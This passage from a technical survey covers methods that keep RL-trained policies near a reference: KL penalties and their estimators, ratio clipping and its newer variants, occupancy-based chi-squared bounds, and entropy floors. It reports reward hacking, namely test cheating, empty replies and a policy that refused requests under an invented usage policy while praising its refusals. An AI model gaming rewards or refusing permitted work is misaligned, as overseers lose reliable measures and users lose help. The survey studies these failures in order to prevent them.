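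Cohen and colleagues then doubled the conversations to 512 tokens, kept the total budget the same, and continued training. The average divergence per token halved, but the teacher's behaviour did not move back toward Mixtral's. Empty replies remained about as frequent with a budget of 10 nats and became more frequent with 20. The longer conversation left more time after the switch to silence. They therefore recommend tracking the total divergence of an episode, since the divergence per token can be low even when behaviour has changed completely.

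The experiment used only three training runs with 20 nats and four with 10. Cohen and colleagues discarded one of the four because its teacher had learned to earn much less reward.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues' remedy is to use a pessimistic imitator as the reference model. It keeps a set of the most plausible hypotheses about the trusted person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks the person for help with the remaining probability. For example:

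| Action | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 | Hypothesis 3 | Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Consult a colleague | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Delete the files | 0 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Ask for help | – | – | – | 0.16 |

If the correct hypothesis is in the set, the imitator never makes an action more likely than the person does. The policy's divergence from the person is therefore no larger than its divergence from the imitator, so a bound on the divergence from the imitator also applies to the divergence from the person. In the table, if Hypothesis 1 is correct, the person never deletes files, and no policy with a finite divergence from the imitator can delete them either.

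The set includes a hypothesis if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of all hypotheses at least as plausible, itself included. If the correct hypothesis is among those considered at the start, and α is less than δ times its starting weight, it stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − δ. The event bound still applies to any harm the person occasionally causes.

The drawback is that the imitator has to ask for help. A policy must be free to choose no action, because the imitator may rule out every action available to the policy. Cohen and colleagues cite a proof that the cubes of the imitator's probabilities of asking have a finite sum over all time. Requests therefore become rare, but they can still be numerous. If the probability at step t were t^−0.4, the sum of the cubes would be finite, yet the imitator would ask about 6,600 times in the first million steps.

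Nobody knows how to compute this imitator efficiently. Several separately trained models could stand in for the set of hypotheses, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover all the relevant hypotheses.

An imitator can also be too confident in unfamiliar situations. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (*On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, 2022) trained neural networks to imitate expert demonstrations of robot tasks. Each network predicts an average action and a spread around it, and the spread shrank toward zero away from the demonstrations. If a policy and its reference have the same spread but their average actions differ by 0.1, the divergence is 0.5 nats when the spread is 0.1 and 5,000 nats when it is 0.001. The penalty then forces the policy to copy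 the reference in situations the demonstrations didn't cover, which made training slow and unstable. The policies learned much better when Rudner and colleagues replaced the network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows away from its data.

### Small changes in actions, large changes in states

A policy can also change its actions only slightly and end up in very different situations. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a simulated insulin pump whose proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. The trained policy usually gives only slightly less insulin than the reference policy, but over time the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range.

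A simpler example uses the same idea as one of their proofs. An agent starts in a good state and can slip into a bad one that it never leaves. The reference policy slips with probability 1% at each step, and the trained policy with probability 2%. Their actions diverge by about 0.004 nats per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the trained policy raises the share of discounted time in the bad state from 50% to 66%. If the probabilities were 0.1% and 0.2% and the discount factor 0.999, these shares would barely change, but the divergence per step would be only about 0.0004 nats.

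Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no penalty on the average divergence between action distributions can guarantee an improvement in true reward, however it is scaled and whether it uses KL or another divergence from the same family. This result depends on the averaging, because a limit on the total divergence over an episode also limits how far the distribution of states the policy reaches can shift, by the data-processing inequality. But the total grows with episode length, so 0.004 nats per step adds up to 4 nats over 1,000 steps.

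Their remedy compares occupancy measures. A policy's occupancy measure gives the share of discounted time it spends in each combination of state and action. Laidlaw and colleagues limit the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' occupancy measures:

χ² = (average of trained share / reference share, under the trained policy) − 1

They assume that the proxy and true rewards have a correlation r above zero in the situations the reference policy visits. If the trained policy never enters a situation that the reference policy never visits, then

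true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Each gain is measured relative to the reference policy, in units of the reward's standard deviation under that policy. If r is 0.8 and the proxy gain is 1, the true gain is at least 0.5 when χ² is 1. When χ² is 4, the lower bound drops to −0.25, so the policy could be worse than the reference.

The proof starts from the proxy reward minus r times the true reward, both in standard units. This difference has variance 1 − r² under the reference policy. Moving to another policy changes the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ², and applying this bound to the difference gives the result. The proof requires only finite variances, so it also covers many heavy-tailed rewards.

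A chi-squared limit is also stricter on rare events than a KL limit. If an event has a probability of one in a million under the reference model, a χ² of 1 lets that probability rise to about 0.1%, compared with 9.5% for a KL divergence of 1 nat. But the chi-squared limit also restricts rare successes, so a policy can't improve much on a reference model that almost never does the task well.

### Results and later tests

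Laidlaw and colleagues estimate χ² because it can't be computed exactly in a complex environment. They train a network, called a discriminator, to tell which of the two policies a situation came from, then reduce the reward by a penalty based on the network's output. They call the method occupancy-regularized policy optimization (ORPO). The table gives median true rewards over five runs, where higher is better. Traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

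| Task | Reference policy | Proxy alone | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Tomato-watering gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

The occupancy penalty did better than the action penalty on every task. The largest practical difference was in glucose control, where the action penalty did no better than the reference policy. These results use the penalty coefficient that scored best on the true reward for each method, and developers would not normally know the true reward.

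For a chatbot that gives one response to each prompt, the action and occupancy measures coincide, because the policy does not affect which prompts it receives. In Laidlaw and colleagues' language-model experiment, changing from KL to χ² still raised the median true reward slightly, from 16.81 to 16.94. The reference model's median was 16.37. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the difference between the two measures to matter for language models that use tools or hold long conversations.

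*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* found that policies trained with ORPO still entered some situations that the reference policy never visits, where the theorem offers no protection. The penalty there should have been enormous, but the discriminator hadn't been trained long enough to recognize these situations. Training it longer greatly reduced such visits. The paper also proves that the error in the estimated ratios shrinks with the fourth root of the number of samples, down to a floor, so halving the error can take 16 times as much data.

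The paper's own method trains the policy against the worst true reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. Its guarantee is

true gain ≥ r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − proxy gain²)

With r at 0.8 and a proxy gain of 1, this gives 0.8 when χ² is 1, while the earlier formula gives 0.5. When χ² is 4, the two formulas give almost the same result. The new method had better worst-case rewards than ORPO in the experiments, but these figures exclude runs through situations the reference policy never visits, because the worst case there has no lower limit. In the pandemic and glucose tasks, the discriminator found no such situations for any policy, though according to the paper it may have missed them.

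## KL penalties and ratio clipping in language-model training

Many of the guarantees in the last two sections assume that the policy stays within a set distance of its reference model. Training code for language models rarely enforces such a limit. It usually uses a KL penalty, ratio clipping or both, and neither bounds how far the policy can move from the reference model.

### β as a price

As the first section described, developers train the policy to maximize its average reward minus β × KL(trained policy ‖ reference model). Exactly one policy reaches the maximum:

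π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here r(y) is the reward for response y, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this formula into the objective gives β ln Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*). Only the second term depends on π, and it reaches its maximum of zero when π equals π*.

An extra β of reward therefore makes a response about 2.7 times as likely, relative to the others. Suppose the reference model for a coding model cheats on its tests with a probability of one in a million, and that cheating earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0.

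| β | Probability of cheating under the best policy | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.015% | 0.0006 nats |
| 0.1 | 2.2% | 0.19 nats |
| 0.05 | 99.8% | 13.8 nats |

If a hack has probability q = 10⁻⁶ under the reference model and earns an extra reward of 1, halving β from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the optimal policy's divergence from the reference model about seventyfold. Doubling the extra reward has the same effect. β sets the penalty per nat of divergence, but how far the policy moves also depends on the rewards. The hack becomes more likely than not once its extra reward exceeds about β × ln(1/q), which is 13.8β in this example. Developers can choose β, but they seldom know in advance how much reward an undiscovered hack will earn.

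If all rewards lie within a range of width R, the best policy does satisfy a density-ratio cap, since it can make no response more than e^(R/β) times as likely as it was under the reference policy. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the cap is about 22,026. With β = 0.005, which Fu and colleagues used in their PAR experiments, the cap is e²⁰⁰, too large to rule out anything of interest. The cap also applies only to the exact optimum, so a policy partway through training can exceed it. If the reward has a heavy upper tail, the normalizing constant Z is infinite and no best policy exists.

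### Estimating the penalty

Training code estimates the divergence from sampled responses. Let u be the reference model's probability for a sampled token divided by the policy's probability for it. Three estimators are in circulation:

- k1 = −ln u
- k2 = (ln u)² / 2
- k3 = u − 1 − ln u

The code adds up the estimates over the tokens of a response. k1 has the right average but can be negative. k3 adds u − 1, which averages zero over the policy's own samples, so the average stays right and no estimate is negative. k2 is never negative either, but its average is off. Take the two answers from the first section, with probabilities of 0.5 each under the reference model and 0.9 and 0.1 under the policy:

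| | Common answer | Rare answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.59 | −1.61 | 0.37 |
| k2 | 0.17 | 1.30 | 0.28 |
| k3 | 0.14 | 2.39 | 0.37 |

The true divergence is 0.37. Training follows the gradient of the penalty, and an estimator whose average equals the true divergence can still have the wrong gradient. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) shows this for k1 and k3.

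When the policy changes, two things happen to the average estimate. The estimate for each response changes, and so does the chance of drawing that response. Code that puts the estimate in the loss captures only the change in the estimates, because automatic differentiation cannot pass through the sampling step. Code that subtracts the estimate from the reward captures only the change in the chances. In the example, the true divergence rises at a rate of 2.20 as the common answer becomes more likely, and the four combinations give these average gradients:

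| | In the reward | In the loss |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | 2.20 | 0 |
| k3 | −2.25 | 4.44 |

k1 in the reward is correct. k1 in the loss is equivalent, on average, to having no penalty: probabilities must add up to 1, so the changes cancel and only noise remains. k3 in the reward has the wrong sign here. It puts a cost of 2.39 on the rare answer and 0.14 on the common one, so training makes the rare answer rarer still and moves the policy away from the reference. Using k3 in both places adds up to 2.20 again.

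k3 in the loss, the version that GRPO made popular, pushes in the right direction. Its average gradient, however, belongs to the KL divergence in the opposite order, reference relative to policy, computed token by token. That order is much worse at discouraging rare harms. Suppose a single decision has a harmful option that the reference model takes one time in a million, and the policy comes to take it half the time. The divergence of the policy relative to the reference is 6.2 nats. In the opposite order it is 0.69 nats, and it would be 0.69 nats if the harm had been one in a trillion.

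Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics with β between 0.05 and 1. With k1 in the loss, some Qwen runs became unstable, as did the Llama runs at every β but one. With k3 in the reward, training collapsed partly or completely at every β. Training was stable with k1 in the reward and with k3 in the loss, and smaller values of β gave higher scores in both cases. At β = 0.05, k1 in the reward gave higher scores than k3 in the loss for both models. The relative gains were 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions for Qwen, and 16% and 4% for Llama.

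They also tested asynchronous training, with responses from an older copy of the policy. None of the four combinations has a correct gradient in that setting, but k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss, with β at only 0.005, stabilized runs that were unstable without a penalty. The reward in the mathematics runs came from checking final answers, so these results concern stability and accuracy more than reward hacking.

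### Ratio clipping as a switch

PPO and GRPO clip by zeroing some tokens' gradients and leaving the rest unchanged. With a range of 0.8 to 1.2, clipping zeroes a token's gradient if its advantage is positive and its ratio is above 1.2, or if its advantage is negative and its ratio is below 0.8. If the sampling and training software compute exactly the same probabilities, all ratios start at 1, so clipping has no effect in code that takes one gradient step per batch.

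Even if clipping did keep every ratio at or below 1.2, a token's probability could rise from 0.0001 to above 0.5 in 47 updates, because the ratio for each new batch is relative to the latest policy.

Because the ratio is a poor guide to how much probability an update moves, as the first section explained, Qi and colleagues propose divergence proximal policy optimization (DPPO), which keeps the switch but changes what triggers it. In its simplest version, the switch turns off when the sampled token's probability has moved by more than a threshold, such as 0.15, and the update would move it further. The two rules can disagree completely:

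| | Rare token | Common token |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 0.0001 | 0.99 |
| Probability after | 0.0005 | 0.80 |
| Ratio | 5 | 0.81 |
| Probability moved | 0.0004 | 0.19 |
| PPO, ratio from 0.8 to 1.2 | off | on |
| DPPO, threshold of 0.15 | on | off |

To find out which updates cause collapse, Qi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 problems that it could already solve, so stable training should reach 100% accuracy. Methods without any limit collapsed, even with the very low learning rates common in this kind of training. They then blocked only updates that lower a token's probability in a below-average response when that probability has already fallen by 0.5 or more. This stabilized training, although such updates never made up more than about 0.5% of the total. Blocking them only after a fall of 0.8 or more did not prevent the collapse.

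The results also depended on which probabilities the rule measured the change from. Sampling and training software can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, even with identical model parameters. When the rule limited the change from probabilities recomputed by the training software, instead of from those that had produced the responses, the gap between the two sets of probabilities grew and performance collapsed.

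DPPO comes with a theorem like TRPO's. The improvement in average reward is at least a computable estimate minus

2 × (largest reward) × T(T − 1) × D²

where T is the length of the response in tokens and D is the largest total variation distance between the old and new policies at any token. For 1,000 tokens, a largest reward of 1 and a D of 0.15, the subtracted term is about 45,000. Average reward can't change by more than 2, so the theorem is empty at the thresholds people use. Bringing the term down to 0.1 would require a D of about 0.0002. A second version of the theorem replaces this term with four times the largest reward times the expected total of the distances over a response. That is tighter for long responses, but it still asks for a total of 0.025 to reach the same 0.1.

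### Newer limits on each update

Several 2026 papers start from DPPO. In *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization*, Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026) split the choice of limit into choosing a divergence and choosing how to estimate it from the sampled token. PPO uses total variation with a plain one-sample estimate. Cai, Guo and colleagues tried four divergences with three estimators, and the best combination was KL with each token's contribution weighted by its probability under the old policy.

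Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) object in *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that a limit on each token lets changes accumulate along a response. An early change also affects everything written after it. Their method, CPPO, is stricter with early tokens and adds a running budget. For example, suppose the per-token threshold is 0.15, the budget is 0.015 per token, and the first ten tokens have each moved by 0.03. Ignoring the small adjustment for position, the allowance for the eleventh token is 0.15 + 10 × 0.015 − 10 × 0.03 = 0.

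The scores below are averages over several benchmarks, in percent, and the last column gives each paper's own best method.

| Experiment | GRPO | DPPO | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues, Qwen3-8B-Base, mathematics | 27.7 | 39.0 | 41.5 |
| Cai and colleagues, Qwen3-8B-Base, coding | 52.4 | 53.8 | 59.7 |
| Mao and colleagues, Qwen3-8B-Base, mathematics | 24.0 | 28.9 | 31.1 |
| Mao and colleagues, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, mathematics | 38.2 | 49.2 | 54.8 |

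The gains are large, and Mao and colleagues' comparison with DPPO is well controlled because both methods measure change the same way and use the same threshold scale. Shuffling the position-dependent thresholds among the tokens made CPPO perform worse, which supports their explanation of why early tokens matter.

Like PPO's clipping, all these methods only switch gradients off, so they never pull a token back once it has gone past the limit. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, replace the switch with a smooth weight. For an update that moves a token's probability further from its old value, the weight is

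1 − (probability moved) / δ

so the push fades as the change approaches the threshold δ and reverses beyond it. This matched or beat the other methods in all six of their settings. Ordinary KL and total variation penalties did worse in the settings where they compared them. Training with no limit at all went well in three settings and lost accuracy in the other three, falling from 0.25 to 0.17 in the most striking case. One detail is puzzling. The paper gives the threshold for these runs as 12.5, and a probability can't move by more than 1. Taken literally, the weight would never have dropped below 0.92, and the push would never have reversed.

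These methods are largely meant to let the probabilities of rare tokens change faster. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *BandPO* that a ratio limit of 1.2 lets a token with a probability of 0.08 rise by only 0.016, which can hold back a good but unusual strategy. When the rare behavior is harmful, this restriction is useful. With a threshold of 0.15, DPPO's rule allows updates that raise the probability of a token that starts at 0.0001 until it is about 1,500 times as likely. Cai and colleagues' best rule never blocks such updates, so the only remaining limit is a separate ratio limit of 10.

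### Whether KL penalties stop reward hacking

In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied reward hacking using a stronger model in place of human judgement, so that they could compare the training reward with a trusted score. They found that adding a KL penalty gave no measurable improvement in the trusted score. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports much the same result with newer models.

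Liu and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, a large open model, as the trusted judge. They trained smaller judges on its scores, which run from 0 to 9, and then trained policies against the smaller judges. When the smaller judges scored without reasoning first, most policies reached the maximum score of 9, but every policy ended up scoring badly with the trusted judge. Larger judges only delayed this. The researchers also trained Llama-3.1-8B against the largest of these judges, based on Qwen3-14B, with KL penalty weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. Reward hacking was similar at every weight.

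This is good evidence against the penalty as people normally use it, though it doesn't show that staying close to the reference model is useless. The experiment varied the penalty's weight but did not cap the divergence. Since GRPO standardizes rewards within each group, one standard deviation of reward offsets 10 nats of divergence at a weight of 0.1, and 1,000 nats at 0.001. Liu and colleagues tested no weight above 0.1. They also put the penalty in the loss, where neither k1 nor k3 has the correct gradient. A stronger penalty, correctly implemented, might have stopped the hacking, but it might also have prevented most of the learning.

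The trusted judge, gpt-oss-120b, could also be exploited. It gave very high scores to policies trained against judges that reason before scoring. Liu and colleagues inspected about 100 responses from one of these policies and found that it consistently refused the request, invented a usage policy that forbade it, and added a note praising the refusal. This policy beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on the creative-writing part of a public benchmark, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. A better score from a trusted judge is therefore weak evidence that a penalty, or anything else, has prevented hacking.

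The penalty helped in some cases. Fu and colleagues improved their model's win rate by raising β from 0.01 to 0.1. In Laidlaw and colleagues' traffic simulation, a KL penalty on actions raised the true reward from −57 to −1.3, although they chose the coefficient by looking at the true reward. But Cohen and colleagues' teacher learned to send empty messages within a fixed budget of 20 nats.

The size of the KL penalty a hack incurs, relative to the extra reward it earns, explains much of this disagreement. The penalty prevents a hack that earns little extra reward or is very unlikely under the reference model. It fails when the hack earns a lot of extra reward or, like the empty messages, requires little divergence from the reference model.

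### Gradient regularization and reference resets

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) replaces the KL penalty with a penalty on the squared length of the gradient of the average proxy reward. The idea is that hacks tend to occur at narrow peaks of the proxy reward, where a small change to an answer makes a large difference to its score. If two answers are nearly equivalent and have close true rewards, a large gap between their scores must be an error. Penalizing the gradient steers training toward flatter regions, where such gaps are less common. To reduce computation, the code computes the gradient at the current parameters and at slightly shifted ones, and uses the difference.

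Ackermann and colleagues illustrate this with a 0.5-billion-parameter model trained on school mathematics and judged by a 1.5-billion-parameter model that could see the correct answers. In the ordinary run, the gradient grew just as reward hacking began, and the true reward collapsed. The gradient penalty prevented the collapse. They also report that the gradient penalty outperformed a KL penalty with reward models, rule-based rewards and model judges, and that it achieved a higher GPT-judged win rate in the reward-model experiments.

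Their proof assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise, but tokens are discrete. They also say it doesn't cover flat regions where the proxy is wrong. For example, if a judge gave full marks to every confident answer, there would be no peak for the gradient penalty to avoid. The penalty also only discourages large values of an internal quantity, and doesn't bound that quantity or any other.

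Ackermann and colleagues also examine reference resets, in which developers periodically replace the reference model with the current policy. The formula for the best policy shows what a reset does to the original limit. If training reaches the optimum before each reset, the next stage multiplies by exp(r/β) again:

π_ref × exp(r/β) × exp(r/β) = π_ref × exp(2r/β), up to a constant

One reset has the same effect as halving β, and nine have the same effect as dividing it by ten. In the example at the start of this section, a single reset at β = 0.1 would raise the probability of cheating from 2.2% to 99.8%.

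In experiments by Ackermann and colleagues, however, resets led to flatter regions where the reward model was more accurate, and improved results on a summarization task. Any benefit can't come from staying close to the original model, because resets let the policy move further away from it. They attribute the benefit to the flatness.

### Training without the penalty

Some recent training recipes omit the KL penalty. Ackermann and colleagues cite GLM-4.5 and Olmo, two families of open models whose recipes omit it for tasks with rule-based rewards. Cai and colleagues removed it from every method they compared. Liu and colleagues left it out by default because they had not seen it improve performance.

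The KL penalty slows learning, and its main purpose is to keep the policy where a learned reward model is accurate. It is less necessary when a program checks the answers to mathematics problems, because the program is about as accurate far from the reference model as near it. Leaving out the penalty also avoids running a second model on every response. Shah and colleagues' asynchronous runs are a reason to keep a small penalty even with such a checker, since it can stabilize training when the responses come from an old copy of the policy.

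Dropping the KL penalty is harder to justify when the checker covers only part of what people want. In the instruction-following experiment described earlier, training a model against a program raised the share of instructions it satisfied from 22% to 41%, but response quality fell by almost half. Keeping the likelihood of responses under a reference model within a set range preserved quality but eliminated more than half of the gain in instructions satisfied.

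## Entropy floors

Once a training recipe drops the KL penalty, the policy can easily settle on a single way of answering. An entropy floor is meant to prevent that. It is itself a limit on KL divergence, but the reference model is one that picks every action equally often. For K actions,

H(π) = ln K − KL(π ‖ uniform)

With ten actions, ln K is 2.30, so an entropy floor of 0.5 nats is the same as a KL cap of 1.80 nats.

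Suppose a policy chooses among ten actions and its entropy must be at least 0.5 nats. If the most likely action has probability p, the entropy is highest when the other nine are equally likely. That maximum is −p ln p − (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/9), which falls to 0.5 when p is about 0.91. The policy therefore can't give any action a probability above about 91%. If it uses only two of the ten actions, the limit is about 80%.

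The floor doesn't restrict which action gets the 91%, so that action can be the worst of the ten. The event bound gives the same figure. If one action in ten is harmful, the probability of harm is 10% under the uniform reference, and a divergence of 1.80 nats from that reference allows it to rise to 91%.

### Bonuses, targets and built-in floors

The oldest method is a bonus, which adds α times the entropy to the reward. As with a KL penalty, the best policy for a single decision then weights each action by exp(reward/α), so a large enough difference in reward makes the policy nearly deterministic despite the bonus. If α is 0.2, one action earns 1 and nine earn 0, the nine worse actions together get 5.7% of the probability. If they earned −1, they would get 0.04%.

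Soft actor-critic (SAC), a common method for controlling robots, adjusts a temperature α during training to reach a target entropy. It raises α when average entropy is below the target and lowers it when average entropy is above. A usual target is minus half the number of joints, which is possible because the entropy of a continuous action can be negative. For a joint whose commands run from −1 to 1, a target of −0.5 nats means random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.15. The target applies to the average over situations, so the policy can be precise in some and noisy in others.

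*Entropy Regularizing Activation* (Kang, Liao and colleagues, 2025) builds the floor into the network's last layer. For robots, this layer rescales the noise on the joints so that total entropy reaches the target in every situation. Training then affects only how the joints share the noise. The proof that the floor holds needs an allowance for the entropy lost when the code confines commands to the permitted range. Kang and colleagues set this allowance to zero in their main experiments because learning it made little difference to performance, so the proof does not strictly cover those runs. The method, ERA, improved SAC's scores by more than 25% on difficult simulated humanoids and dogs, but only slightly on an older set of simpler robots.

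They also tried a floor of 0.6 nats on an image classifier with ten classes. The floor prevents the classifier from giving any class a probability above about 89%, yet accuracy rose slightly, from 93.61% to 93.82%. The floor does no harm there because a classifier outputs its most likely class, whereas a policy that samples its actions will sometimes take less likely ones.

### What maximum-entropy training makes robust

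Entropy bonuses have one proved benefit. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, show that maximizing reward plus entropy also maximizes the worst-case reward over a certain set of changes. For a single decision, with α at 1, let an adversary replace the reward r with any r̃ that satisfies

ln Σ exp(r(a) − r̃(a)) ≤ ε

where the sum runs over all actions. The lowest average reward the adversary can force is then

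average of r + entropy − ε

Since ε is fixed, the policy with the most reward plus entropy also has the highest worst-case reward. For example, if two actions have rewards of 2 and 1 and ε is 1, a policy that always picks the first action is guaranteed a reward of 1, while one that picks it 73% of the time is guaranteed 1.31.

The set leaves out rare disasters. If the true reward of one action is 1,000 lower than the training reward, ε must be at least 1,000 to include that change, which lowers the guaranteed reward by the same amount. Over many steps, ε limits the total change along the whole path, so the adversary can concentrate the changes on the situations the policy visits most.

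*If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) proves, as a converse, that for any set of rewards there is a training reward whose maximum-entropy policy has the best worst case over that set. But that training reward is the logarithm of the robust policy's probabilities, so computing it requires finding the robust policy first.

A second theorem covers changes to the environment, with more conditions. Rewards must be positive and the environment's randomness must have finite entropy. The policy must also train on a different, pessimistic reward, which for an episode of T steps is

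(ln r)/T + entropy of the next state

The result is a lower bound on the original reward in the worst environment within a set. An environment belongs to the set if the following quantity, added up over the steps of an episode, averages at most ε:

ln ∬ p(s′ | s, a) / p̃(s′ | s, a) da ds′

Here p and p̃ are the probabilities of the next state s′ in the old and new environments. The ratio is large when a likely outcome becomes unlikely and infinite when a possible outcome becomes impossible, so the theorem does not cover a new wall across a previously open path. For discrete actions, ε is at least T times the policy's average entropy per step, so more entropy gives a larger set.

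Eysenbach and Levine acknowledge that the pessimistic reward is hard to compute in most environments, and that their set differs from the ones robust control normally uses. In experiments that went beyond the theorem, a simulated robot trained with an entropy bonus learned many routes for pushing a puck and often got around an obstacle added later, while a robot trained without the bonus almost always hit it. On a peg-insertion task, they searched for the worst displacement of the hole. Only the maximum-entropy policy still succeeded at 1.5 and 2 centimetres, and neither policy succeeded beyond that.

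### When entropy misleads

The same bonus can steer a policy away from tasks that need precision. Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025), in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, give an example with actions between −1 and 1. A negative first action leads to a good state and any other to a bad one. In the good state, actions between −0.1 and 0.1 earn 1 and all others earn −20. In the bad state, every action earns −1. With α at 1, and ignoring a small discount, the two states compare as follows:

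| | Good state | Bad state |
|---|---|---|
| Reward under the best policy | 1 | −1 |
| Width of the range of usable actions | 0.2 | 2 |
| Entropy (logarithm of the width) | −1.61 | 0.69 |
| Reward plus entropy | −0.61 | −0.31 |

The bad state has the higher total because the policy can act at random there without further loss. The best maximum-entropy policy enters it 58% of the time. In the experiment, SAC settled on the middle of the wrong half of the range, while PPO learned the correct half.

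Zhang and colleagues prove that adding certain states to any environment with continuous actions can make the maximum-entropy policy as bad as the worst policy in the original, while leaving the best ordinary policy as good as before. More training does not help, because the bad policy is the optimum of reward plus entropy. The theorem shows that such environments exist, but not that they are common.

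The experiments suggest that the problem occurs in practice. SAC did worse than PPO at steering a fast vehicle, flying a quadrotor and controlling a four-legged robot, but better on three other tasks. At one point where the vehicle was about to leave its path, SAC's value estimates were higher for an action that took it further off. A second network, trained on the same data without the entropy term, correctly gave the highest values to a small region of steering and braking actions. The second network corrected most of SAC's errors on the vehicle and the quadrotor when it was used wherever the two disagreed strongly.

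### Entropy collapse in reasoning models

Language models soon lose most of their entropy in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains them on problems with checkable answers. In *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO. The model's entropy started at about 0.25 nats per token, dropped sharply within 50 steps and soon approached zero.

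Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, explain the fall by the kinds of token that training changes:

| | Token was likely | Token was unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| In a good answer, so training raises it | entropy falls | entropy rises |
| In a bad answer, so training lowers it | entropy rises | entropy falls |

Most sampled tokens have high probability. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control*, that the model was consistently more confident in its good answers than in its bad ones. The top-left case therefore dominates.

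Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective*, cite a law that Cui and colleagues fitted in 2025 to link entropy H to performance R:

R = −a × exp(H) + b

When a is positive, performance rises as entropy falls, reaching a maximum of b − a at zero entropy. A model that starts at 0.25 nats achieves about half of its possible gain by the time its entropy has halved. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (Shen, 2025) proves a related result for a simplified policy with a separate parameter for every token in every context. The norm of the policy gradient is at most twice the entropy summed over the response, so learning stalls as entropy approaches zero.

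Entropy bonuses, the obvious remedy, bring little improvement here. Shen reports that Cui and colleagues found that changing the size of the bonus left validation accuracy unchanged on some mathematics tasks. In Li and colleagues' experiments on Qwen3-4B-Base, adding a bonus to GRPO moved the average score on three benchmarks from 47.2% to 47.0%. Xu and colleagues saw a gain, from 45.5% to 47.8% on six benchmarks, but making only one update per batch, without a bonus, gained twice as much.

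Shen's explanation is that the bonus pulls the policy toward the uniform distribution over the whole vocabulary, where nearly every token is wrong. His bound on the resulting loss of reward includes the term

α × length × ln(vocabulary size)

when only one response is optimal. With α at 0.01, 1,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, this is 115, far more than the reward of 1 for a correct answer. The real loss may be much smaller, but the theorem no longer promises anything. In a synthetic test with 100,000 actions, a bonus helped when 10 or 15 of them were optimal and did not help with five or fewer. Shen's own method, AEnt, computes the bonus over only the most likely tokens and adjusts α as training proceeds.

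### Newer ways to hold entropy up

A strict floor on every token would damage a language model's answers. With 100,000 possible tokens, a floor of 0.5 nats forces at least 3% of the probability away from the most likely token. A 500-token response would then contain about 16 tokens other than the most likely one, many of them in places where only one token makes sense. Kang and colleagues avoid this by changing only the update, not the sampling. They average the entropy of the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each response. If this average is below 0.45, they compute the update as if the good responses had come from a sharper distribution, which pushes the model's actual distribution to spread out.

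The ERA paper proves, under five assumptions, that its correction keeps entropy above some positive constant. One assumption is that entropy already has a positive minimum at some point during training. Another limits how far ordinary updates can lower entropy, and the correction has to outweigh them. The proof also rescales the advantages, a step the code omits. This version of ERA usually works, but it doesn't guarantee a minimum entropy as a clamp would.

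Other methods act on the updates in different ways:

- Clip-higher raises PPO's upper ratio limit, for example from 1.2 to 1.28, so that unlikely tokens in good answers can gain more.
- Clip-Cov and KL-Cov restrain the updates that would lower entropy most.
- Chen and colleagues make the ratio limits depend on each token's probability, and change them over time so that entropy rises and later falls.
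- Xu and colleagues' method, OPEFO, estimates how much each token's update will change entropy. It then strengthens the updates that raise entropy and weakens those that lower it until the two roughly cancel.
- Li and colleagues' method, Entrocraft, discards the good responses in a batch when entropy is too low and the bad ones when it is too high.

Giving larger advantages to high-entropy tokens can backfire. Hao and colleagues found that once entropy began to fall, two such methods made it collapse faster than plain GRPO did, because high-entropy tokens also undergo the largest changes.

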